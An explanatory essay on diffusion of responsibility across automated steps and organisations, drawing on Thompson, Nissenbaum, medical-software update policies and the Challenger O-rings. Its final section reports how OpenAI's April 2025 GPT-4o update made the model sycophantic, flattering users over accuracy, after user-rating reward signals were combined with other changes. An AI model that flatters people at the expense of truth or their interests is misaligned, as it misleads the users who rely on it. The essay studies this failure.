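# Diffusion of responsibility across automated steps and separate organisations

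## What is the problem of many hands?

In moral and political philosophy, the problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to a bad outcome but none of them can fairly be held individually responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about it under that name in 1980, with government officials in mind. Philosophers of technology later applied it to software, where programmers, suppliers, managers and operators all shape what a system does. A closely related idea is the diffusion of responsibility, in which responsibility for one outcome is spread over so many people that none of them feels answerable or is treated as answerable. Both ideas apply to large systems that change in small steps, since each step has its own author and the harm may come only from the steps together.

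In a hypothetical case, a bank screens loan applications with a scoring model licensed from a vendor, who trained it on several lenders' repayment records. The bank's data team prepares each applicant's file with a program that fills gaps in employment history with a standard value, which lowers the applicant's score by about 15 points. Last spring a risk manager, worried about a weak quarter, raised the pass mark from 600 to 620. A loan officer sees the score and the word "decline". She may overrule it, but she has forty files to get through before the evening. The applicant is a nurse who has never missed a payment and who spent three years out of work looking after her father. She scores 611. She would have got the loan under the old pass mark, and also under the new one without the standard value, because she would have scored 626. Who wronged her, if anyone did?

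The nurse's score comes from an automated layer, a step that software carries out without a person deciding the individual case. The bank's arrangement also involves organisational separation, which means that the design, supply, operation and oversight of one system are divided among teams or firms that each see only a part. The vendor never sees her file, and the risk manager has never heard of the standard value. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2023) also uses the example of a loan applicant, and notes that a computer can process only the kinds of data it is equipped to receive. The nurse could explain the three years to a human adviser, who might be moved by them or might be prejudiced against her. An automated system gives her no chance to explain and may still reproduce prejudice, because models often learn from decisions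 that biased people made.

### What "responsible" can mean

The word "responsibility" covers several things, which is part of the difficulty. Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, since it requires only that someone's act or omission helped to bring about the outcome. Everyone in the bank's chain is causally responsible, and so is the vendor. Blame requires more. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, on which people are blameworthy for harms that they caused through faulty action.

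Legal liability is a duty to compensate. Courts often base it on fault, but under strict liability a firm must pay even if nobody shows that it did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability, and so overlook everything about responsibility except who pays.

The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum (a regulator, a court, an oversight committee, sometimes a journalist) can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. An accountable person need not be at fault. As Cooper and colleagues note, an institution may designate someone because of their rank, their ability to pay or their ability to give an explanation.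 The bank's head of lending might owe the nurse an explanation for a refusal he had no part in.

All of these concern answering for what has happened, which philosophers call backward-looking responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is the task of seeing that something does or does not happen. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* describes a many-hands problem for each. In the backward-looking problem, something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible. In the forward-looking problem, a group needs to act together to accomplish something. The bank has a forward-looking problem that is easy to miss when looking for someone to blame: nobody had the job of checking the standard value against the new pass mark.

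Under most theories, whether someone is to blame depends on whether they contributed to the harm, had control over what they did, knew or should have known what would follow, and had a reasonable alternative. The nurse's case is awkward because everyone involved met some of these conditions but had a different excuse. The analyst who chose the standard value contributed and had control, but the pass mark was then 600 and the lost points rarely changed a decision. The risk manager knew that a higher mark would turn more people away, but not that some of the low scores were artefacts. The officer could have overruled the score, but had only a number and perhaps two minutes' reading to go on. The vendor could have warned its customers about incomplete files, but could not see how this customer filled them.

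### Thompson's argument about public officials

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) started from the modern state, where so many officials contribute in many ways to each policy that it is hard to identify who is responsible. He thought the two usual replies to this difficulty both "distort the notion of responsibility".

One reply, the hierarchical model, holds the person highest in the chain of authority responsible. Anonymous student notes on the article, archived as Wikisum's *Thompson*, trace the model to the sociologist Max Weber and give Thompson's main objection as the fact that superiors have imperfect control over subordinates. Thompson (2014) raises a further objection in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, that a leader who ritually "takes responsibility" suffers few consequences and often cuts short the search for the people who did something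 wrong. The same ritual occurs in business, with more serious consequences for the leader. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned when the company's cheating on emissions tests came out, and Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* reports that he accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing.

The collective model puts responsibility on the organisation as a whole. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, grants that this has advantages, since the organisation can pay compensation and reform itself, and no individual takes unfair blame. But if only the organisation is responsible, then its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each of them did. An official who protested against a policy is judged the same as one who pushed it through. The model also still affects individuals, because people bear the consequences of a sanction and must carry out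 any reform. Thompson accepts fining organisations but objects to holding only them responsible.

In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) defends personal responsibility on two criteria. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. People either meet the causal criterion or do not, but the second criterion, which he calls volitional, has degrees, so one official can be more responsible than another. These degrees of fault do not have to match shares of compensation, as they might in law.

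Thompson devotes much of his argument to showing that common excuses fail. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in an organisation, where one official can easily replace another. The loan officer could truthfully say it about the refusal letter. Thompson replies that the excuse shifts responsibility to the substitute, who can then make the same excuse, and so on until no one is responsible. To block this, he borrows a test from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

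Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. An oil executive can't plead ignorance of a drilling team's skipped procedure if he should have known that strong pressure to finish fast makes such mistakes probable. "I had no choice" usually means that the official did not choose the range of options, as with Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. This limits what we can blame the official for but does not remove all blame. Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly, because even if nobody caused "the environmental harm" from an oil spill, someone failed to take the usual precautions at the well.

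This recovers a good deal of individual responsibility, probably more than most inquiries look for. But Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has given every individual a due share of blame, the harm can exceed the sum of what they did. As a remedy, he proposes forward-looking responsibility for the design of organisations.

His criteria are good at finding mistakes, such as a skipped precaution or an ignored warning, but are less useful when there are none. His examples tend to hide this further limit because they are mostly disasters that involved mistakes. In the bank there may be none to find, because each decision was defensible given what its maker could see, and describing the outcome more narrowly reveals only a sensible default and a cautious pass mark. The strongest case for blame under his scheme is negligent ignorance, meaning that someone senior should have known that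 settings in a scoring system interact, just as the oil executive should have known about haste. Whether that is a fair demand depends on how visible such interactions are from inside an organisation.

### Four barriers in computing

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, applied the problem to software in a 1996 essay, which named four barriers that keep people from answering for the harm computer systems do. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues restate these barriers and revise them for machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in data rather than rules written by a programmer.

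The first barrier is many hands. No one in a software firm is in charge of every development decision. Separate groups of engineers build separate modules and borrow others from outside. The finished program also depends on hardware and on other programs that may be unreliable, so after an accident it can be hard to tell a fault in the code from a fault in the machine. The second barrier is the "bug". Developers speak of errors as natural hazards of any large program, which implies that nobody is at fault. The third is the computer as scapegoat. Once people have found one explanation for an injury, they underestimate the part that other people played. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which is a cause but has no intentions. The fourth is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products, while their licence terms disclaim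 responsibility for what the products do.

These barriers obstruct different parts of judging who is to blame. The problem of many hands obscures who caused the harm, and blaming bugs obscures whether anyone was at fault. Scapegoating blames a machine instead of a moral agent. Ownership without liability lets a firm that may well be blameworthy decline to answer for the harm.

Machine learning complicates all four. One group formulates the problem and picks the data, another chooses a type of model, developers train many versions and keep the one that does best on some measure, and another group monitors the model in use. A bias in the data can enter early and grow at later stages. Many builders also start from a pre-trained model that a large company released for general use. That model is also the product of many hands, so the problem recurs inside each component. It can also become unclear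 who is owed an answer. If a model makes more errors about one population, everyone in that population has faced a higher risk, even though only someone who is refused receives a letter.

The nature of bugs changes too, because some error is inherent in statistical prediction. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can reply that the system is performing as promised. If the patient's family rejects that answer, the developers can call the miss a bug, and if the family rejects that too, they can return to the expected error rate. The margin of error results from people's decisions, though it looks like a property of the system. The 2022 paper adds that the human user, like the computer, becomes a scapegoat when a manufacturer blames the driver or operator for misusing a system whose interface was misleading.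 Its example is Tesla and accidents involving the Autopilot feature. On ownership, vendors now cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors away from their models.

The paper treats the barriers as consequences of how firms produce and sell software, not necessarily as essential features of software itself. It also uses an example from computer science to argue against fatalism. Much of the field set about designing training methods that cope with biased data, and came to expect this of developers, rather than dismissing discriminatory outputs as bugs or as an unavoidable property of statistics. The example is encouraging, but researchers had learned to measure that kind of harm. Someone would first have to notice a harm that arises only from the combination of a default value and a pass mark.

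### A definition, and the difference between a gap and diffusion

Thompson defined the problem as a difficulty in identifying who is responsible. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart proposed a stricter definition in their 2015 book, which is quoted in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). They say the problem occurs when we can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of the individuals responsible for it. *The Problem of Many Hands*, an earlier article by van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), had reached a similar view by considering climate change, a harm to which very many people each add a little.

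The two definitions give different answers when an investigation succeeds. Suppose the bank reconstructs every decision behind the nurse's refusal and establishes what each person knew. If someone was negligent, the difficulty was in identifying who was responsible, and the inquiry has removed it. If everyone had an adequate excuse but the bank as a whole still did wrong, the problem in the stricter sense remains even though all the facts are known.

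A drawback of the stricter definition is that it assumes a collective can be morally responsible when its members are not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that some philosophers think only individual human agents can be morally responsible, while others think a group such as a corporation can be responsible independently of its members. An individualist would instead have to describe the bank example as a harm for which no one is responsible.

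That description is what the literature calls a responsibility gap: a bad outcome for which no one meets the conditions of responsibility. It differs from diffusion, and either can occur without the other. If the officer noticed the nurse's spotless record and signed the refusal anyway, trusting that somebody else had checked the model, and if the data team trusted that the officer would catch mistakes, then responsibility is diffuse but there is no gap, because people who could have done better failed to. If one careful programmer built and ran a whole system alone, and it failed in a way that nobody could have foreseen, there is a gap and nothing diffuse about it. (Formal work on decision procedures gives both terms narrower senses.)

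Diffusion can nevertheless turn into a gap. *Diffused responsibility*, on software that supports doctors' decisions, argues that gaps result from "mismanaged diffusions of responsibility" and are not an inevitable result of using such software. When nobody settles who answers for what, each person's knowledge and control may shrink until no one has enough of either. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* likewise blames institutional fragmentation, not uncertainty about whether machines are agents. This seems right for the bank, since management could have assigned someone to test the settings together. It fits the lone programmer less well. Whether learning machines create gaps even in well-run institutions is a separate dispute.

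Splitting work between organisations makes the problem harder to manage, because it removes the person who could assign the task. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* makes this point about automated cars, whose parts and software often come from distributed networks of developers with no clear hierarchy. Thompson's hierarchical model at least identified someone to hold responsible, even if unfairly. The vendor and the bank are linked by a contract, but no one has authority over both the model's training and the pass mark.

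## Why does each change look too small to examine?

The standard value and the pass mark were two settings in a lending system that may have hundreds, and the bank's staff adjust such settings all the time. Even a manager with authority over all of them would usually see the adjustments one at a time, each with a short justification and a small expected effect. Careful people can therefore approve every change in a series even if none of them would have accepted the combined effect.

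Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures on X-rays and reads 90% of images correctly. Over a year, the company releases twelve updates to the model or its settings. Each has a sensible purpose, such as running faster or accepting images from an older scanner, but lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. By December, the software reads 84% of images correctly, so errors have risen from 10 to 16 per 100 images, an increase of 60%.

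### Review thresholds and the moving baseline

No organisation can examine every change closely, so many set a review threshold, which requires closer examination only for changes of a certain size or type. If the company requires a clinical study only when it expects an update to reduce accuracy by more than one point, none of the twelve updates requires a study, although together they reduce accuracy by six points. A developer could avoid the threshold deliberately by splitting a large change into smaller ones, but the loss can go without close review even when nobody intends it.

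Thresholds based on the type of change can also miss edits with large effects. A firm may review new features but approve changes to numerical settings without review, assuming that a small edit has a small effect. The bank raised its pass mark by editing one number, and a whole band of applicants lost their loans. In Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine*, researchers warn that "often unrecognized parametric updates" to medical software can cause large and costly mistakes. Some legal rules also use thresholds for single changes.

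The second mechanism is a moving baseline, which means comparing each version with the one before it instead of with a fixed earlier version. The X-ray company checks July's version against June's. This is reasonable, because hospitals are using June's version and any difference must come from July's update. But June's version has already lost three points, and the comparison leaves out that loss. Suppose the company's rule is that no update may be more than one point worse than the reference version. The third update would fail if the reference were the original software, because it brings the total loss to 1.5 points. Every update passes when the reference is the previous version, however, so the rule sets no limit on how far accuracy can fall.

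### How many cases it takes to see a small loss

The company will probably test each version before release, and its managers may assume that a test would reveal any loss. Whether it does depends on the number of X-rays. Suppose the testers run the old version on one random set of images and the new version on another. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of half a point, which statisticians call 80% power. They also accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of images that each version needs is

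n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and the figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% error rate and the 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 89.5%, the square bracket comes to 0.184 and the squared difference to 0.000025, so each version needs about 58,000 images. For the whole fall from 90% to 84%, the bracket is 0.224 and the squared difference 0.0036, and about 490 images per version are enough.

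Most of this gap comes from the square in the denominator. That square alone means a loss twelve times as large needs about 144 times fewer images. Here the figure is about 118, because results vary somewhat more at 84% accuracy than at 90%. The same rule applies to website tests. Kohavi (2012), in a talk on online experiments at Microsoft, pointed out that detecting a change of 0.1% takes 10,000 times as many users as detecting one of 10%. He recommended starting an experiment on 0.1% of users and enlarging it in stages. This catches serious faults early, but a small loss can go undetected in the early stages.

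A company with 490 test images per version would therefore detect the whole year's loss four times out of five, but any single half-point loss only about 4 times in 100. If it draws fresh images for each of the twelve tests, there is roughly a 60% chance that none of them shows a significant loss. The testers can then truthfully report "no significant difference" each time, and their managers may wrongly take this to mean that there was no loss.

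Running both versions on the same images reduces the number of images needed, often by a lot. Images that both versions read correctly or both misread cancel out, so the comparison depends only on images that exactly one version reads correctly. If d is the share of such images, the number needed is approximately 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)². Suppose an update breaks 1.25% of readings and repairs 0.75%, so that d is 2%. Detecting the half-point loss then takes about 6,300 images. If the update only breaks readings, detecting the same loss takes about 1,600 images, and detecting a six-point loss takes about 130. Using the same images saves nothing if the two versions make unrelated errors, but successive versions of one program usually share most of their mistakes.

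So weak testing is partly a choice, at least where a company has images with known answers and can run old and new software side by side. The company has less choice when it wants to know how people respond, because an A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old, and a person who has used one version can't try the other without being influenced by the first.

Even a sensitive test misleads if it measures the wrong thing. Kohavi describes a bug that gave Bing users very poor search results during an experiment. Distinct queries rose by more than 10% and revenue by more than 30%, because people had to search more and the advertisements looked useful by comparison. A team that judged the change by those two measures would have kept it.

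### Combinations of changes, and small effects on many people

The fourth mechanism is that testing changes separately misses their combined effect. Together, the standard value and the new pass mark excluded the nurse and every other applicant with an employment gap whose score would otherwise have been between 620 and 634. For example, an applicant who would have scored 634 lost 15 points and got 619, one point below the pass mark.

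Testing the changes in sequence helps a little. A trial of the new pass mark would have used files that already contained the standard value, so the total would have included the extra refusals. But a risk manager who raises a pass mark expects more refusals and has no particular reason to ask which of them come from a default in another team's program. To isolate the interaction, the bank would have to compare the system with neither change, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. The interaction is the combined effect of the two changes minus the sum of their separate effects. In a trial that divides cases equally among these four versions, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many cases as detecting a single change's effect of the same size.

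Twelve changes can be combined in 4,096 ways. Kohavi reported that Bing was running more than 50 experiments at once, which allowed for about ten million versions of the site, too many for anyone to check. His approach was to assume that experiments in different areas of the site did not affect one another, then run statistical tests on pairs and notify the owners of any that did. This seems a sensible compromise, and twelve changes make only 66 pairs. It can still miss an effect that needs three changes to appear, or one that is too small for the test to detect. OpenAI suspected a combined effect of this general kind after a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model.

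Finally, a change can look small because the reviewer sees a percentage rather than a total. If the X-ray software reads two million images a year, an update that lowers accuracy by half a percentage point adds 10,000 wrong readings a year. A reviewer who sees "0.5%" on a form may treat it as a rounding error. Companies readily calculate such totals for revenue. Kohavi, for example, valued a 0.1% change in Bing's revenue per user at $1 million a year. They have no comparable count of wrong readings unless someone decides to keep one.

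An average can also conceal how a loss is distributed. A half-point drop in accuracy means that, on balance, one patient in 200 gets a wrong reading instead of a right one, perhaps a missed fracture, while the others notice nothing. Other losses are small and evenly spread. If 100 million people each wait one extra second a day for a new sign-in page, together they lose almost 28,000 hours a day, although each person has little reason to complain.

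### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug trials can have a moving baseline. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than an agreed margin. A drug that passes may become the comparison for the next trial, so a series of drugs can all pass even if each is slightly less effective than the last. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether repeated updates could gradually make medical software less accurate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers specify in advance what kinds of change they would make and how they would check them, and then release updates without further FDA intervention.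 The proposal did not settle what the checks should be, so the researchers simulated several options.

The imaginary software sorts patients into those who have a condition and those who do not. Its two performance measures are sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was no more than 5 percentage points worse than a reference version on either measure and better on at least one. Without this margin, a company could never accept a slight loss on one measure in exchange for a large gain on the other.

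In the first simulation, the manufacturer proposes a long series of versions. Each is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsens alternates from version to version. Each version is acceptable when compared with the one before it, but after two of them the software is 1.25 points worse on both measures. In a second simulation, described in the study as more realistic, the proposals improve for fifteen rounds, then switch between worsening and improving every ten rounds. The table gives the average specificity and sensitivity at the end of each simulation, in percent.

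| Policy | Comparison required for a new version | Steady deterioration | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None, because it allows no updates | 78.7 / 78.8 | 69.7 / 69.7 |
| Blind | None, because it approves every update | no better than guessing | 71.2 / 71.1 |
| Reset | The last approved version | 71.9 / 71.5 | 80.1 / 80.1 |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.8 / 77.9 | 74.9 / 74.9 |
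| BAC | Every version approved so far | 78.1 / 77.8 | 79.9 / 79.9 |
| BABR | As BAC, with a looser limit after clear improvements | 78.2 / 77.7 | 79.9 / 79.9 |

Reset, which uses a moving baseline, approved about nine updates on average under steady deterioration in the first simulation and lost roughly seven points on both measures. Baseline, BAC and BABR prevented nearly all of that loss. But Baseline did badly in the second simulation because, once the software had become much better than the original, a version could be far worse than its predecessor and still pass a comparison with the original. Reset did well there, probably because a version worse on both measures fails even against its immediate predecessor, whereas trade-offs in the first simulation made every version better at something.

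A fixed reference point is therefore not enough once a system has improved. BAC, short for "bad approval count", tests a candidate against all approved versions, oldest first, and rejects it at the first failure. Every test carries some risk of approving a bad version by chance, so BAC also keeps the sum of those risks within a moving window of 15 rounds at or below 0.2. BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", allows more of this risk when a version proves clearly better than the last benchmark.

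Strict policies delay real improvements for patients while the tests accumulate evidence. When Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose every proposal was four points better than the current version, BAC and BABR ended at about the same accuracy as the looser policies but reached it later. Averaged over the whole period, specificity was about 75.5% under the strict policies, 77.0% under Reset and 79.0% under Blind.

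A more serious limitation is that these are simulations in which the patients stay the same. In another experiment, the ranking of the versions changed over time, so a bad update could look good for a while. BAC then ended at about 63% on both measures, whereas leaving the original software alone would have given 77%. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier protection holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, which hospitals can't count on. The journal version by Feng et al. suggests tracking the scores of all earlier proposals to see whether their ranking is shifting.

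### Kahn's railway

The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar pattern in markets in his 1966 essay on "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was the loss of passenger rail service in Ithaca, New York. The train was the only reliable way in and out of town in bad weather. In good weather, people reasonably preferred to drive, take the bus or fly, and train fares did not cover the cost of the service. The service ended, which left travellers without reliable transport in bad weather.

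Suppose that 5,000 residents would each have paid $20 a year, or $100,000 in total, just to know that the train was there. If they bought only $60,000 worth of tickets, and the service cost $90,000 to run, the railway would have closed even though the residents valued it at more than its cost. They chose between a train and a car on a particular morning, and no one ever asked them whether the town should have a railway. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn's view that a consumer could be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty".

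Like the travellers, the people who approve software updates answer a narrow question each time, and together their answers settle a larger question that they may never have considered. But the travellers were separate buyers with no duty to one another, and none of them could have kept the railway open by thinking harder. A company that approves twelve of its own updates can consider the larger question at any time. Kahn noted that a business makes larger decisions than its customers, because it anticipates the effect of many purchases each time it decides. By that comparison, the X-ray company is more like the railway's managers than its passengers, and so has less of an excuse than the passengers did.

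In Kahn's case, the person who decides also bears at least part of the loss, as when a traveller who drove all summer is stranded in January. But a developer who accepts a slightly worse reading of X-rays will probably never meet the patient. A market may do better than a series of approvals in this respect, because buyers have some reason to consider what they could lose themselves.

The analogy fits best where several firms make the changes. The bank, its vendor and a supplier of credit records are in much the same position as Kahn's travellers, and none of them can decide for the others. According to Living Economics, Kahn's remedy is to offer people the large alternatives as a bundle, so that they can choose the outcome itself. It assigns this task to government, but adds that governments often fail to do it because they are short-sighted or defer to special interests. A single firm can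 apply the remedy to its own updates without government.

### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch these rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, the gas eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, but the shuttle returned safely.

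Damage reappeared on a flight in February 1984. By then Thiokol had calculated that the gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had held in a laboratory test. An entry in NASA's problem-tracking system listed the erosion as no constraint on future launches. In less than two and a half years, NASA's standard had gone from no damage to any damage within the calculated maximum, which was only 0.005 inches below the erosion simulated in the test. The 1981 case remained the deepest erosion that inspectors found on a primary ring in that type of joint, but damage became more frequent.

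A stricter safety check on the joints also probably made the seals less safe, by interacting with the putty that protected the rings. Technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joint, and NASA raised the pressure for this check in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol came to suspect that the air was blowing holes in the putty, and that the holes directed jets of hot gas onto the rings. Inspectors had found one ring problem in these joints in the first nine flights. After NASA adopted the higher pressure, they found ring problems on more than half the missions.

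*System Effects*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains NASA's decisions by what she calls the normalization of deviance. A first decision to accept an anomaly becomes a precedent when the flight succeeds. Later decisions build on it, until people regard as normal what they once considered a departure from the design. Flight results made this easier, because several flights without damage might follow one with a damaged ring, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Some incidents were so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur, and others recurred so regularly that the rocket seemed to be behaving as predicted. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her calling this "an incremental descent into poor judgment", in which no one thought they were gambling with lives.

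Vaughan adds that NASA's structure hid the seriousness of the problem from those who could have intervened. Review boards relied on the project engineers' analysis, and safety staff heard about a problem only if engineers had classified it as serious. In effect, the engineers whose judgement had drifted set the threshold for review. She found the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia, 17 years after Challenger. By then, NASA had grown used to insulating foam striking its shuttles.

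This account may be incomplete, because some engineers never accepted the deviation as normal. The Commission printed memoranda from 1977 to 1979 in which engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the joint's design unacceptable, one of them warning of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch the night before because of the cold. The joint was at about 31 degrees Fahrenheit when Challenger took off, compared with 53 on the coldest earlier flight. An account based on shared beliefs has to explain why the people who did not share them lost the argument. Vaughan answers, in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade managers that the launch was unsafe. This is plausible, but it means that NASA had come to demand proof of danger, and managers can be blamed for that culture.

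The Commission put more weight on communication. It found that the people who made the final decision did not know the rings' recent history or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch, and would very probably have delayed it if they had. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. Vaughan disagrees about the facts as well as the emphasis. She holds that everyone at NASA knew of the problem and its history and had misjudged the risk. Both could be partly right, because an official could have known that the rings sometimes eroded without knowing how often it had happened recently or who was objecting.

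Sources also disagree about whether anyone at NASA broke the rules. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarises Vaughan as finding that nobody did. But according to the Commission, NASA failed to enter the 1981 damage in its tracking system, although it entered other anomalies there. In March 1983 it also waived its own requirement for a reliable backup seal, less than a week before the next launch and outside the formal control board. Two officials said the waiver was approved so that the launch could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this. A waiver is itself a procedure, so Vaughan may be right that nobody technically broke a rule, but it still looks as if some people at NASA knew they were setting a standard aside.

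It is also unclear how well the theory predicts accidents. Shuttles returned from every mission with anomalies, and NASA accepted many that never destroyed a shuttle. Vaughan's account explains how an organisation can lose sight of a danger, but not how to tell in advance which accepted departures are dangerous. It is easier to establish that the baseline moved than what the people who moved it were thinking. An organisation can check for movement by comparing today's standard with the one in the original design, without settling the dispute over what those people thought.

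### The cost of examining everything

None of this shows that small changes usually do harm. Kohavi reported that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they targeted, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. Some changes in the middle group may still have done harm, since a half-point loss would often have been too small to count as significant. But many small changes are useful, and some repair earlier damage, so an organisation that delays all of them also harms people.

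Fully reviewing one version of the software could take a specialist about a year. If establishing the correct reading of an X-ray takes two minutes, preparing 58,000 of them takes about 1,900 hours. Even if all twelve updates were harmless, there would be about a one in four chance of a false alarm, with at least one test wrongly indicating a loss. According to an FDA research summary, most modifications are minor or come in rapid succession, and a new dataset for each may not be practical. The summary proposes reusing a central benchmark dataset. That saves labour, but developers who repeatedly test against the same data may end up with software that works better on the benchmark than on patients.

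Regulators could prevent gradual decline by forbidding updates, but *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* argues that this would sharply limit what patients could gain from software that learns. Forbidding updates does not guarantee safety either. In the second simulation by Feng and colleagues, the policy that allowed no updates performed worst, about ten points behind the best.

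They suggest a compromise in which an automatic policy handles routine updates and human experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years. Something like this makes sense because the X-ray company can't test every update on 58,000 images, but it could compare the current version with the original, and with the best version since, on a few hundred images every few months. This check would find a loss only after some of it had affected patients, and it wouldn't show which update was responsible. To find out, the company would have to remove the updates one at a time and measure the effect of each, which is slow and gives a misleading answer when two updates cause the harm together.

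## What happened when separately approved changes were combined?

Two AI developers have published accounts of products that got worse after several changes, each of which had looked acceptable to the staff who approved it. OpenAI described an April 2025 update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users. Anthropic described a decline in its programming tool, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. Each company chose what to disclose, but outsiders have checked parts of the accounts through interviews with OpenAI employees and logs kept by Claude Code users.

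### How OpenAI merged its changes to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. For each update, staff test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it before launch.

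OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and the weights determine which responses score higher when the signals conflict.

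The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of a user, and brought in fresher data, among other changes. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

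A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.3 higher. The new signal from user ratings, after weighting, scores the flattering answer 0.2 higher. If staff add only that signal, the candid answer still leads by 0.1, so training still favours candour. The same is true if they add only a different signal, perhaps one for a warm tone, that also favours flattery by 0.2. If they add both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training favours flattery. Someone who tested either signal alone would see, at most, a weaker preference for candour.

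The real update may not have worked this way. OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a simpler explanation. It reports that teams at OpenAI examined the ingredients of the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published just after the rollback, likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. If one signal caused most of the problem, the update is a weaker example of an aggregate effect than OpenAI's longer account suggests. The two explanations could both be true if the ratings were the largest contributor and the other changes used up the remaining margin. Training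 the same update without the ratings signal would help settle this, but neither of OpenAI's statements gives results for such a version.

### What the tests showed before launch

OpenAI also tested the merged model, so separate testing can't be the whole explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had produced many versions with slightly different recipes, and that staff narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Staff then tried these on some users in an A/B test. A version they called HH performed best. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

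The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, also looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and staff also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the company's launch reviews.

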